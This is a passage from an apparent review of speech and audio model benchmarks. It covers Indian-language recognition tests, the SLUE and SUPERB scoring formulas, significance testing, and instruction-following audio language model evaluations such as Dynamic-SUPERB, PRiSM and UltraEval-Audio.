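| Studio recordings | 41.5 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Phone calls (Hindi only) | 59.9 | 42.1 | 24.9 |

The results are better evidence for varied training data than for either model. IndicWav2Vec's recognizer was trained only on Kathbath, while IndicWhisper was also trained on speech from the other collections in the table. On Kathbath, where both had the same kind of training data, they perform about equally overall, though IndicWhisper is better in Hindi and Urdu and much worse in Sanskrit (45.6% against 37.0%). The comparison therefore does not show that Whisper is a better starting point than an encoder pretrained on Indian languages.

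### Spontaneous speech and flexible spelling

Newer tests suggest that read sentences make Indian speech recognition look much easier than it is. IndicWav2Vec's Hindi recognizer had a word error rate of 12.2% on the read sentences in Kathbath. *Dialect Matters* (Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) tested a Hindi version of IndicWav2Vec on Vaani, where people describe pictures in their own words, and reported a word error rate of 50.4%. The rate was at least that high on all 29 related languages and dialects tested.

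A few hours of dialect speech can make a large difference. Dhasmana and colleagues fine-tuned another encoder on 7.2 hours of Marwari, a dialect of Rajasthani, and its error rate on the related dialect Jaipuri was 30.1%. When they added standard Rajasthani, bringing the total to 16.8 hours, the error rate was 30.9%.

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, recorded 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages from 36,691 speakers, about 30 times as many speakers as in Kathbath. They keep the full test set private so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. Their scoring accepts several spellings of a word, because writers of Indian languages often spell English loanwords in different ways.

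Sarvam Audio, a commercial system from India, had the lowest error rate in most of the languages. It got 5.0% of words wrong in Hindi, but 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili, two northern Indian languages that Kathbath does not cover.

The team's transcripts may favour IndicConformer, an open recognizer for Indian languages, because it produced the first drafts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, which people then corrected. It ranked first or second in those four languages and no higher than fourth in any other. Fewer systems support these four, which could also explain its higher ranks.

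Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, cover all 22 constitutionally recognized languages with about 100 hours of speech and also accept alternative spellings. For one part of the collection, the team recorded 5,099 people across 356 districts. For the other, it took clips from internet videos and kept those on which three speech recognizers disagreed or in which a classifier detected noise, laughter or similar sounds.

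IndicConformer did best on both sets, but the error rates of the leading systems rose from 10–15% on the field recordings to 27–34% on the internet clips. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe rose from 35.8% to 89.0%. The team chose the clips for their difficulty, so these figures don't estimate error rates on ordinary videos.

### VākQA: spoken questions in Telugu

The recognition tests since Vistaar are more realistic, but they still do not measure understanding. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) measures it for Telugu, with 2,001 spoken questions (2.53 hours) from quiz videos on YouTube. The questions cover science, general knowledge, politics, history, culture and geography. The system gets no passage to search, so it must understand the question and supply the answer itself.

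Software found the questions and answers in the videos, and five annotators checked them against the audio and translated them into English. A language model scores each of a system's answers from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct answer. Akkiraju and colleagues first checked this method against five native speakers' ratings of 400 answers. Google's Gemini's scores matched the speakers' ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Exact word matching reached only 0.37, because it marks "March 23" wrong when the correct answer spells out the number.

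The next table shows the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only system they tested with both speech and text.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| Correct English translation | 3.52 |
| Telugu transcript from SeamlessM4T, fine-tuned for Telugu | 3.40 |
| Telugu speech | 3.28 |
| Telugu transcript from IndicWhisper | 3.09 |
| Best transcript followed by machine translation into English | 2.80 |

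As on SLUE, a pipeline with a good recognizer did slightly better than a model that processed the audio directly. Small mishearings can completely change a question. When asked aloud for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, probably because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. It correctly answered mango when given the question in writing.

Translation caused other errors. A question about "our country's first satellite" clearly means India in Telugu, but Gemini answered the English version with Sputnik.

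The gap between the two recognizers may be partly an artefact, because the fine-tuned SeamlessM4T also produced the first transcripts of the questions. Gemini also grades its own answers, although in a check against human raters it was 0.28 points stricter on average. Only one system took speech as input, so VākQA's results cannot yet be used to rank speech models.

Two other benchmarks test spoken assistants in Indian languages. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tests whether assistants can carry out spoken requests in six of these languages by calling software tools. Pipelines beat end-to-end speech models in every language. *IndicFDB* (2026) tests how voice agents handle pauses and interruptions in ten languages spoken in India. None of the seven systems tested was both fast and reliable when a speaker paused.

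## Single scores, and whether differences are real

Someone choosing an encoder often wants one number instead of a table of fifteen results. Combining the results is awkward because higher is better for some metrics and lower is better for others, and their scales differ. For example, a strong BLEU score for speech translation is about 26, while a strong keyword accuracy is about 97. SLUE averages its metrics as they are, whereas SUPERB first rescales each one.

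### The SLUE score

Shon and colleagues defined the SLUE score in 2021 as the average of recognition accuracy, entity F1 and sentiment F1. Recognition accuracy is 100 minus the average word error rate on the Parliament speeches and the interviews.

SLUE score = (recognition accuracy + entity F1 + sentiment F1) / 3

The best pipeline of 2021 had word error rates of 9.3% and 11.1%, an average of 10.2%, so its recognition accuracy was 89.8. Averaging that with its entity F1 of 71.8 and its sentiment F1 of 65.5 gives a single score of 75.7.

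A score of 100 is not a realistic target. The text model given the correct transcripts scored 82.7. The second round of human labels had an F1 of 79 on entities and about 63 on sentiment, which would give an overall score of about 81 even with perfect transcription.

Systems with very different strengths can also end up close together, as these two do. Both use wav2vec 2.0 Base.

| System | Recognition accuracy | Entities (F1) | Sentiment (F1) | SLUE score |
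|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, no language model in the recognizer | 80.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| End-to-end, with a language model | 85.8 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 65.9 |

The end-to-end system scores slightly higher, but it would be a poor choice for detecting annoyed customers.

In Phase 2, Shon and colleagues dropped the score, partly because it might discourage people from building systems for individual tasks. A plain average would also have weighted the new tasks very unevenly, and question answering would have decided most comparisons. The best possible transcript raised frame-F1 by 40.5 points over the end-to-end system in question answering, but raised ROUGE-L by only 3 points in summarization.

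### The SUPERB score

The SUPERB score avoids this problem by measuring each result against two reference points. Feng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SUPERB @ SLT 2022*, used it for a competition, and ML-SUPERB adopted it. For an encoder u,

score(u) = (1000 / |T|) × Σₜ (1 / |Iₜ|) × Σᵢ [ (sₜᵢ(u) − sₜᵢ(FBANK)) / (sₜᵢ(best) − sₜᵢ(FBANK)) ]

Here T is the set of tasks, Iₜ is the set of metrics for task t, and sₜᵢ is the encoder's result on metric i of task t. The fraction is 0 for an encoder that matches filterbanks and 1 for one that matches the best result. The same formula works for error rates, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative. The formula averages the fractions within each task, then across tasks, and multiplies by 1000.

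The table works this out for XLS-R with ML-SUPERB's ten-minute training sets, using the figures that Shi and colleagues published in 2023.

| Task | Metric | Filterbanks | Best | XLS-R | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition in one language | Error | 72.1 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 0.956 |
| Recognition in all languages | Error, ordinary languages | 62.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 1 |
| | Error, five-utterance languages | 58.3 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 1 |
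| Language identification | Accuracy | 11.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Both together | Accuracy | 35.9 | 75.1 | 55.6 | 0.503 |
| | Error, ordinary languages | 62.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 1 |
| | Error, five-utterance languages | 58.9 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 1 |

The first fraction is (72.1 − 39.7) / (72.1 − 38.2) = 0.956. The joint task averages (0.503 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.834. The score is 1000 × (0.956 + 1 + 1 + 0.834) / 4 = 947.5.

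### One failed task can decide a ranking

With ten minutes of training speech, XLSR-53 transcribed better across languages than the English-only HuBERT Base, with a character error rate of 33.9% against 39.8%. But its SUPERB score was lower, at 528.8 against 831.9. The next table splits the scores by task, each of which can contribute up to 250 points.

| Task | XLS-R | HuBERT Base | XLSR-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
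| Recognition in one language | 238.9 | 216.1 | 166.7 |
| Recognition in all languages | 250.0 | 184.2 | 212.9 |
| Language identification | 250.0 | 224.5 | −20.2 |
| Both together | 208.5 | 207.1 | 169.4 |
| Score | 947.5 | 831.9 | 528.8 |

Language identification accounts for about 245 of the 303 points between XLSR-53 and HuBERT Base. XLSR-53 identified the right language only 6.6% of the time, worse than filterbanks, so the task subtracts points from its score. With an hour of speech, its language identification accuracy no longer collapsed, and XLSR-53's overall score was slightly higher than HuBERT Base's (894.0 against 884.9).

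Without language identification, HuBERT Base would still lead the ten-minute ranking by 810 to 732, mainly because it made fewer errors in monolingual recognition (42.8% against 49.5%). Shi and colleagues note that the XLSR models were unstable on that task with little training speech, particularly in Asian languages such as Mandarin.

### Scores shift when the best model changes

The fraction depends on the best result in the comparison, so a new encoder can lower the scores of older ones. In Shi and colleagues' report on the 2023 ML-SUPERB challenge, MMS-1B joined the comparison and set new best results on most metrics. XLS-R's score fell from 947.5 to 734.9, although its listed ten-minute error rates had not changed, and HuBERT Base's score fell from 831.9 to 650.8.

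The older encoders kept their order in this case, but the relative weight of the tasks changed. One percentage point of language identification accuracy now changed the score by about 3.4 points instead of 4.5, a drop of about a quarter. A point of error in one-language recognition changed it by 6.4 instead of 7.4, a drop of about an eighth. This shift in weight could be enough to reverse the order of two encoders with similar scores.

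The hidden one-hour leaderboard of the same challenge was that close, with NWHC1 at 966.5 points and XLS-R at 962.0. XLS-R was better at language identification and on both metrics of the joint task, and the two were almost level at recognition in all languages. NWHC1 won because its error rate in single-language recognition was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference of 15.7 points in the score. MMS-1B had the lowest error rates on both recognition-only tasks, but it scored 933.9 because it identified languages less well.

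The 2025 ML-SUPERB challenge averaged each system's ranks instead. This requires no reference model, but a narrow win counts the same as a wide one.

### Hidden recordings at SLT 2022

Feng and colleagues fixed the reference points for their competition, held at the 2022 Spoken Language Technology workshop (SLT). Filterbanks still scored 0, and the methods that led the SUPERB leaderboard when it opened on 15 October 2021 set the 1000 mark. New entries therefore could not lower old scores, and a strong encoder could score above 1000, as WavLM Large did with 1242.

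The competition used ten of SUPERB's fifteen tasks. Researchers could tune their systems on the public data, but for the hidden track they had to submit their encoder, and the organizers trained the heads. The organizers had a gender-balanced group of 60 people read English sentences aloud, and split the recordings into training, development and test sets of one to five hours per task. The hidden track had the same tasks as the public data but different speakers, texts, recording conditions and amounts of labelled speech.

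The hidden tests were much harder. HuBERT Base's word error rate rose from 6.42% on SUPERB's public test to 37.25% on the hidden one, and the rate for filterbanks rose from 23.18% to 91.54%. The smaller training sets probably explain much of this, but the new recording conditions may also have contributed.

Some rankings also changed between the public and hidden tests. WavLM Base had a lower diarization error rate than HuBERT Base on the public test, but a higher one on the hidden test (10.29% against 9.45%). WavLM Large still led on the hidden test, but by only 0.37 percentage points over HuBERT Large.

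Small details of audio preparation could matter as much as the choice of encoder. One entry padded the start of each recording with silence equal to a tenth of its length before HuBERT Base processed it. This cut the speaker verification error from 13.92% to 12.98%, more than the 0.44-point gap between HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base.

*The ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge* (2025) also used hidden datasets. It tested frozen encoders with a trained linear layer in one track and with k-nearest neighbours in another.

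### Counting operations as well as errors

The SLT organizers also measured model size in parameters and computation in multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of neural network arithmetic. They estimated the number of operations by running each encoder on 32 LibriSpeech recordings of varying length. The estimate ignores how efficiently a particular chip performs the operations, so it does not give the running time.

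| Encoder | SUPERB score, hidden data | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 1242 | 4,326 | 315 |
| WavLM Base+ | 1027 | 1,670 | 94 |
| HuBERT Large | 957 | 4,324 | 317 |
| HuBERT Base, further trained on distorted speech | 912 | 1,669 | 95 |
| HuBERT Base | 784 | 1,669 | 95 |
| MelHuBERT, one vector every 10 ms | 630 | 2,424 | 90 |
| DistilHuBERT | 617 | 826 | 27 |
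| MelHuBERT, one vector every 20 ms | 460 | 1,110 | 90 |
| Chimera MelHuBERT | 104 | 271 | 23 |

WavLM Base+ outscored HuBERT Large with less than 40% as many operations. Parameter count and operation count both matter. For example, the two MelHuBERT models, versions of HuBERT that start from a spectrogram instead of the waveform, have the same number of parameters, but the 10-millisecond version needs more than twice as many operations because it processes twice as many vectors.

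The SUPERB score does not include model size or computation. The organizers plotted these against the score so readers could decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller encoder.

The MelHuBERT scores also show a weakness of the formula. Feng and colleagues argue that a small improvement should earn more when the baseline and the best result are close together, because such a task is harder. But in noise removal the two were so close that a small gain produced a large fraction. Filterbanks had a PESQ of 1.530 and the reference 1.569, on a scale that runs to about 4.5. The 10-millisecond MelHuBERT had 1.624, so its fraction for this metric was (1.624 − 1.530) / (1.569 − 1.530), or about 2.4.

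This model got 156 of its 630 points from noise removal, only one of the ten tasks. Noise removal also accounts for about 130 of the 170 points by which the model beat the 20-millisecond version, which was better at phoneme recognition, speech recognition and translation.

### MiniSUPERB: a similar ranking at lower cost

Running SUPERB also takes a lot of computing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniSUPERB*, tried to reproduce its ranking with far less, so that researchers could check an encoder during development.

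They kept four tasks (speech recognition, speaker identification, noise removal and separating two voices), used about 10% of the training data and made the heads smaller. They also changed when the encoder runs. In SUPERB, the frozen encoder processes its input again at every training step, although its output for a given recording never changes. MiniSUPERB runs the encoder once per recording and stores the vectors on disk. If C_enc and C_head are the operations for one step of the encoder and the head, the costs are

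SUPERB: C_enc × N + 3 × C_head × N

MiniSUPERB: C_enc × n_store + 3 × C_head × n

where N and n are the numbers of training steps and n_store is the number of steps needed to store the vectors. The factor 3 assumes that adjusting a head takes twice as much work as running it. For the four tasks together, the change cut operations by about 97%.

For speech recognition, storing a Large encoder's vectors takes 354 gigabytes of disk space, compared with 1.3 for the audio, and the full SUPERB training set would need 1,866. Speaker identification needs only 3 gigabytes, because its head averages the vectors over time and the software can store just the averages.

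Wang and colleagues ranked 11 entries (ten encoders and filterbanks) with their own version of the SUPERB score. Its correlation with the SLT competition's ranking was 0.982, which means that only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. When they used only speech recognition and speaker identification, the correlation was 0.909 with the SLT ranking and 0.954 with the ranking on SUPERB's original ten tasks.

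Including filterbanks and several weak encoders inflates these correlations, and the order of strong encoders is harder to reproduce. For example, HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large swapped places, but their MiniSUPERB scores differ by only about one point in 1000, based on the published results.

MiniSUPERB may rank models in the same order as the competition for different reasons. Both place HuBERT Base just above wav2vec 2.0 Base. But in MiniSUPERB, wav2vec 2.0 Base is slightly better at three of the four tasks, including speaker identification (53.93% against 53.16%), where HuBERT Base leads by six points with the full training data. HuBERT Base ranks higher only because of its noise removal score, which averages PESQ and STOI directly. STOI varies about four times as much between encoders, so it has most of the influence on that score.

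The method broke down with 1% of the training data, as the SUPERB tests had with that amount. No encoder identified more than 4.13% of speakers, and TERA beat both HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base at separating voices.

### Which differences are significant

A score gap can also arise by chance, because another set of test recordings would give slightly different results. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gaps between four Large encoders were statistically significant. They calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two encoders were equally good (the p-value), and counted the gap as significant if this was at most 0.05.

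The significance test depended on the task. Classification used McNemar's test, which counts only the recordings that one encoder got right and the other got wrong. Speech recognition used a test that compares the two systems' errors on matching stretches of speech. Translation used repeated random samples of the test sentences to check how often the gap persisted.

| Task | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Data2vec | WavLM | Pairs with no significant difference |
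|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification (error) | 5.99 | 5.65 | 5.73 | 3.77 | Data2vec with HuBERT and with wav2vec 2.0 |
| Diarization (error) | 5.75 | 5.62 | 5.53 | 3.24 | All pairs without WavLM |
| Speech recognition (error) | 3.76 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.36 | HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, Data2vec and WavLM |
| Phoneme recognition (error) | 3.29 | 4.75 | 2.55 | 3.22 | HuBERT and WavLM |
| Intent classification (accuracy) | 98.76 | 95.68 | 98.31 | 99.31 | HuBERT and Data2vec |
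| Emotion recognition (accuracy) | 67.58 | 65.64 | 65.29 | 68.87 | wav2vec 2.0 and Data2vec |

Most differences across the benchmark were statistically significant, but many in speaker verification and diarization were not. WavLM clearly led on both tasks, and the non-significant differences were among the other three models. Sorting by diarization error would rank Data2vec second, wav2vec 2.0 third and HuBERT fourth, although there was no reliable difference among them in the tests.

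A larger gap between two scores can be less certain than a smaller one. In query by example, wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.0506, Data2vec 0.0628 and HuBERT 0.0353. The gap of 0.0122 between wav2vec 2.0 and Data2vec was significant (p = 0.017), but the gap of 0.0153 between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT was not (p = 0.119). The test compares the average gap with how much the results vary, so a few searches with extreme results can make a large gap unreliable. In noise removal, the encoders had nearly equal scores, but the small differences were significant because they were consistent across recordings.

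The p-values also need some caution. Six pairs of encoders on 20 scores make 120 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about six of them would look significant by chance even if all the encoders were equally good. The tests compare saved predictions, so they do not cover what might change if someone trained the heads again. The published error rates for speech recognition suggest that retraining matters. In the SUPERB website figures that Wang and colleagues list, HuBERT Large is ahead of wav2vec 2.0 Large (3.62% against 3.75%), but the 2024 significance table reverses the order (3.76% against 3.62%). The p-value for that pair is 0.061, so neither order is well supported.

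Dinkel and colleagues checked repeatability in their 2026 competition by running submissions on different machines. For most models, the scores differed by less than 1%. The top three teams in classification averaged 91.2, 90.8 and 90.0, so the winner's lead was smaller than the variation the organizers considered normal. The winner, THUVoice, led because of its results on the hidden tests, including one for fake speech, while the runner-up was the best on music and everyday sounds.

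## Testing models that answer instructions

An audio language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model. It takes a recording and an instruction such as "identify the emotion", and answers in text or, in some newer models, in speech. A benchmark for such models needs only test recordings, instructions and correct answers, whereas a test with a trained head needs labelled training examples and a training run for each task. Adding a task to the benchmark therefore takes little work, but the score depends on whether the model followed the instruction and how the evaluators marked the answer, as well as on what the model recognised in the audio.

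### Dynamic-SUPERB: 33 tasks with listed answers

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined 33 tasks and 22 English datasets into the 55 classification tests of *Dynamic-SUPERB*. They wrote basic instructions by hand and had ChatGPT rephrase them, which gave 10 to 30 versions per task. Each instruction lists the allowed answers in the form "The answer could be A, B, or C". Scoring requires an exact match, so if the correct answer is "happy", the reply "The answer is happy" counts as wrong.

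No existing model had been built for this kind of test, so the team trained four. The table shows the accuracy of Whisper-LLM, which joins Whisper's encoder to the language model LLaMA, on tasks it was trained on (with different recordings) and on new tasks. The pipeline is Whisper followed by ChatGPT.

| Type of task | Whisper-LLM, practised | Guessing, practised | Whisper-LLM, new | Pipeline, new | Guessing, new |
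|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 77.6 | 49.9 | 8.7 | 65.0 | 11.8 |
| Speaker | 91.7 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 40.1 | 50.2 |
| Meaning | 55.7 | 41.0 | 20.9 | 69.3 | 33.1 |
| Noise and distortion | 91.0 | 45.9 | 59.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Emotion and tone | 66.3 | 67.1 | 6.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Sounds other than speech | – | – | 15.9 | 9.8 | 23.4 |

Whisper-LLM scored below chance on four of the six types of new task. Random guessing always picks a listed answer, but a language model can write something else, so a score below chance may come more from failing to follow the instruction than from failing to process the audio.

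When the models were tested on tasks they had trained on, rewording the instructions made little difference to results on content, speaker and meaning tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to spot familiar words in the instructions without really understanding them.

### Phase-2: 180 tasks from many contributors

*Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) expanded the benchmark to 180 tasks covering speech, music and everyday sounds. Huang, Chen and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute, and between March and July 2024 they received more than 140 proposals and accepted over 120 tasks. A contributor describes the task and the licence of its data on GitHub, where an editor checks for major problems and duplicates. The contributor then uploads the data and submits the task files, and editors suggest improvements until the task is ready. In one contributed task, the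 model has to give the part of speech of every word in a spoken sentence.

Phase-2 replaced exact matching with three scoring methods:

- For classification, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches.
- For numerical answers, GPT-4o extracts the number from the reply, or returns "N/A" if there is no usable one. The benchmark reports how often this happens.
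- For transcripts and translations, the usual metric is applied to the raw reply, so an introductory phrase counts as errors.

The benchmark penalizes unusable answers by dividing a model's error rate on its usable answers by the share of answers that are usable. In diarization, a pipeline of Whisper and LLaMA gave a usable answer for 7% of recordings, and its error rate on those was 74.8%. The reported figure is therefore 74.8 / 0.07, or about 1,069%.

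The next table gives results on tasks adapted from SUPERB. They are not directly comparable with SUPERB scores, because the team shortened the test sets and replaced some of the data.

| Task | Whisper and LLaMA | SALMONN-13B | Qwen2-Audio | WavLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (error) ↓ | 34.0 | 2.8 | 36.7 | 6.9 |
| Phoneme recognition (error) ↓ | 100.1 | 24.6 | 101.0 | 100.0 |
| Keyword spotting ↑ | 36.5 | 2.0 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
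| Emotion recognition ↑ | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75.8 | 12.1 |
| Intent classification ↑ | 36.5 | 5.5 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Speaker verification (chance is 50) ↑ | 45.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 |

No model was good at everything. Across the whole benchmark, none beat the pipeline at speech recognition or language understanding, but every audio language model beat it on tasks about the speaker and the tone of voice, because a transcript leaves out that information.

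Some failures look like misunderstandings of the task. SALMONN-13B had a word error rate of 16.1% on Spanish audiobooks but 99.2% on SUPERB's Spanish sentences. Both are read speech, so the audio alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but answers in the wrong language could. The pipeline's 34.0% word error rate on English audiobooks is also far worse than Whisper's usual performance, probably because LLaMA changed or added to the transcript.

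### Marking errors

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's decisions matched human labels on 148 of 150 classification answers and 138 of 150 numerical ones. Because GPT-4o may change over time, they also scored the benchmark with LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model whose decisions matched the human labels on 139 of the 150 classification answers. The two judges gave very different accuracies for keyword spotting.

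| Judge | Whisper and LLaMA | Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 60.5 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 30.0 | 59.5 | 31.5 |

Qwen-Audio-Chat ranks first of these four models with one judge and last with the other. So a judge can agree with people on 93% of a small sample and still rank the models differently from another judge on a particular task.

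Fixed scoring rules can fail when a model's answer isn't in the expected format. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), Foo, Yang and colleagues had people mark 185 answers that were hard to score because of their format. A language model matched the human marks in 97.2% of cases, while the benchmarks' own text-matching rules matched them in only 26.0%. These answers were chosen to be difficult, so the rules do better on ordinary ones. *SonicBench* (2026) tells models to answer only "A" or "B", but many add extra words, so its scoring program tries several rules in turn to find the answer.

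### Sensitivity to wording and format

*ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models handle changes to an instruction. It varied the wording (including spelling and grammar mistakes), the required output format and the number of tasks in one request. The basic tasks were recognizing speech, emotion and the speaker's gender, translating from English to Mandarin, and describing sounds. An answer in the wrong format counted as empty, even if its content was right.

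Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most variations but failed when the answer had to be in JSON, a structured data format. The same problem severely lowered its scores on combined tasks. Much of the loss came from formatting, since repairing the JSON raised its score. GPT-4o Audio often added commentary to its answers. The best models reached only about half of the maximum on a summary measure of all variations.

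After training on varied instructions, Qwen2-Audio followed combined requests about twice as often and format requirements about 56% more often, but it lost some of its earlier abilities. Li and colleagues also point out that most published evaluations use instructions like those in the model's training, which makes the results optimistic.

Multiple-choice scores can also shift greatly when the order of the choices or the wording of the question changes, according to *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025). *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the F1 of older models by up to 0.10. It suggests that newer models are largely unaffected, but its wording experiment covered only the older ones.

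A model can also score consistently across prompts without perceiving the audio well. *VocalGrad* (2026) tests, for example, whether models can tell if a voice is getting louder or softer. Open models scored close to chance with every version of the prompt. Rewording it changed their answers but not their accuracy.

### Questions that need no listening

Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. One item in MMAU, a multiple-choice benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, asks for the source of "the moo sound". Foo and colleagues measured this by giving eight models the questions from three benchmarks without the audio.

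| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Share of the score kept | Share of the gain over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72% | 42% |

The models kept 60 to 72% of their scores, partly because guessing alone would earn 25 points on MMAU. The last column, calculated from the published averages, corrects for guessing. After this correction, text alone still accounts for 29 to 45% of the models' performance.

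Accuracy fell most on speech questions when the audio was removed, by 25 to 28 points. Foo and colleagues report that about 96% of the questions that needed audio could be answered from a short fragment. That figure is too high, because a question counted as answerable if any one fragment led to a correct answer. Random guessing among four options for each of five fragments would be right at least once about 76% of the time.

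To test whether a model uses the voice or only the words, evaluators need to compare it with a system that has only the transcript, as Phase-2 does with its pipeline. Removing the audio does not show this. *ReListen* (2026), which uses hour-long recordings, includes both no-audio and transcript-only baselines. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six models on emotion with the words and the voice separated. Accuracy was highest when the words alone gave strong clues and fell sharply when only the voice did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall but showed the same pattern.

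### PRiSM: writing down the sounds

Phone recognition is a harder test of listening, because the system has to write the sounds a speaker made rather than the standard pronunciation of the words. In *PRiSM*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven specialized systems with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's open Qwen3-Omni. Their metric, the phonetic feature error rate, counts how many features of a sound are wrong, so writing "b" for "p" is a small error because the two differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate.

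The English test covers American dialects and non-native accents. The other tests use languages that the specialized systems had not trained on.

| System | English (three datasets) | DoReCo (45 languages) | VoxAngeles (95 languages) | Tusom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiIPA | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| W2V2P-XLSR53 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 31.9 |
| ZIPA-CTC-NS | 10.6 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 23.1 |
| POWSM | 17.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
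| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.7 | 105.3 | 19.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.0 | 150.2 | 49.0 | 117.1 |

The specialized systems did better overall, but the DoReCo averages exaggerate their lead because they are dominated by a few answers in which the audio language models repeated themselves or wrote long invented passages. Gemini had an error rate below 50 on 86% of the DoReCo recordings and above 100 on only 1%. On accented English from the Speech Accent Archive, Qwen3-Omni (9.1) was almost level with the best specialized system (8.9). But a program that only converts text to standard pronunciations scored 10.2 there, so results on that dataset are weak evidence of how well a model listens.

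The effect of varied training languages is clearest in a second test, where the systems have to list the phones a new language uses. MultiIPA and W2V2P-XLSR53 start from the same encoder, but MultiIPA was trained to recognize phones in seven languages and W2V2P-XLSR53 in more than 40. MultiIPA had an F1 score of 40.9 and W2V2P-XLSR53 had 56.9. A version of W2V2P-XLSR53 with an encoder pretrained only on English reached 51.3. The gap was smaller in ordinary phone recognition, where the average error rate over the three tests on unseen languages was 21.3 for MultiIPA and 21.0 for W2V2P-XLSR53.

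Specialized systems also rely partly on which sounds are likely. When Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced some sounds in a recording with silence, POWSM and the ZIPA systems still output phones for the silent parts.

### UltraEval-Audio: one framework for many benchmarks

*UltraEval-Audio* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 existing and new benchmarks in one toolkit, covering 14 kinds of task and ten languages. The toolkit stores instructions in separate files, so evaluators can change them without changing the code, and runs each model in its own software environment. Separate modules clean up the answers before scoring. The published results use each developer's own instructions and settings where available, which is fair in one sense but does not show how well a model performs with other wordings.

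The understanding leaderboard averages 13 results for speech recognition, translation and emotion. The table shows three of them with the overall average.

| Model | TED talks (error) ↓ | Mandarin internet speech (error) ↓ | Emotion ↑ | Average ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.8 | 4.8 | 56.8 | 84.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.0 | 5.6 | 59.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 16.8 | 46.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 4.8 | 28.9 | 33.2 | 73.8 |
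| MiDaShengLM | 146.5 | 16.6 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 126.1 | 51.5 | 62.7 |

Open Chinese models led the commercial American ones, largely because of their results in Mandarin. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on English TED talks. A single bad result can also pull down a model's average. MiDaShengLM was accurate on most datasets, but its error rate on TED talks was 146.5%. An error rate of 5% on the talks would raise its average from 68.5 to about 79.4.

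A second leaderboard tests models that answer aloud. A speech recognizer transcribes each answer, and a program or a language model scores the transcript, so recognition errors can count against the model. GPT-4o Realtime led with 74.0, ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni with 63.7. On 170 listening questions from China's official test for foreign learners, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 95.7% and the newer Qwen3-Omni only 40.3%. Shi and colleagues do not explain the drop, which may have more to do with how Qwen3-Omni phrased its spoken answers than with its Chinese. They acknowledge that their metrics do not measure whether a reply's tone suits the conversation.

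### LoASR-Bench: speech recognition in 25 languages

*LoASR-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) tested transcription in 25 languages from nine families using Common Voice. It describes these languages as low-resource, but they include Spanish, French and Catalan, with 549 to 2,670 hours of training speech, as well as Telugu and Malayalam, with one hour each. Because XLSR-53 is a self-supervised encoder, it needed training on each language before testing. The table gives average error rates.

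| Model | 12 languages listed as Latin-script | 13 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 | 27 | 62 |
| Whisper Medium | 23 | 50 |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 42 | 44 |
| Qwen2-Audio, not fine-tuned | 203 | 393 |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 33 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 26 | 38 |

Qwen2-Audio's error rates exceeded 100% because it wrote a lot of text nobody had said. Fine-tuning it on each language removed most of these errors. Qwen3-Omni was the best model on many individual languages, but Whisper Medium had a slightly lower average error rate on the first group.

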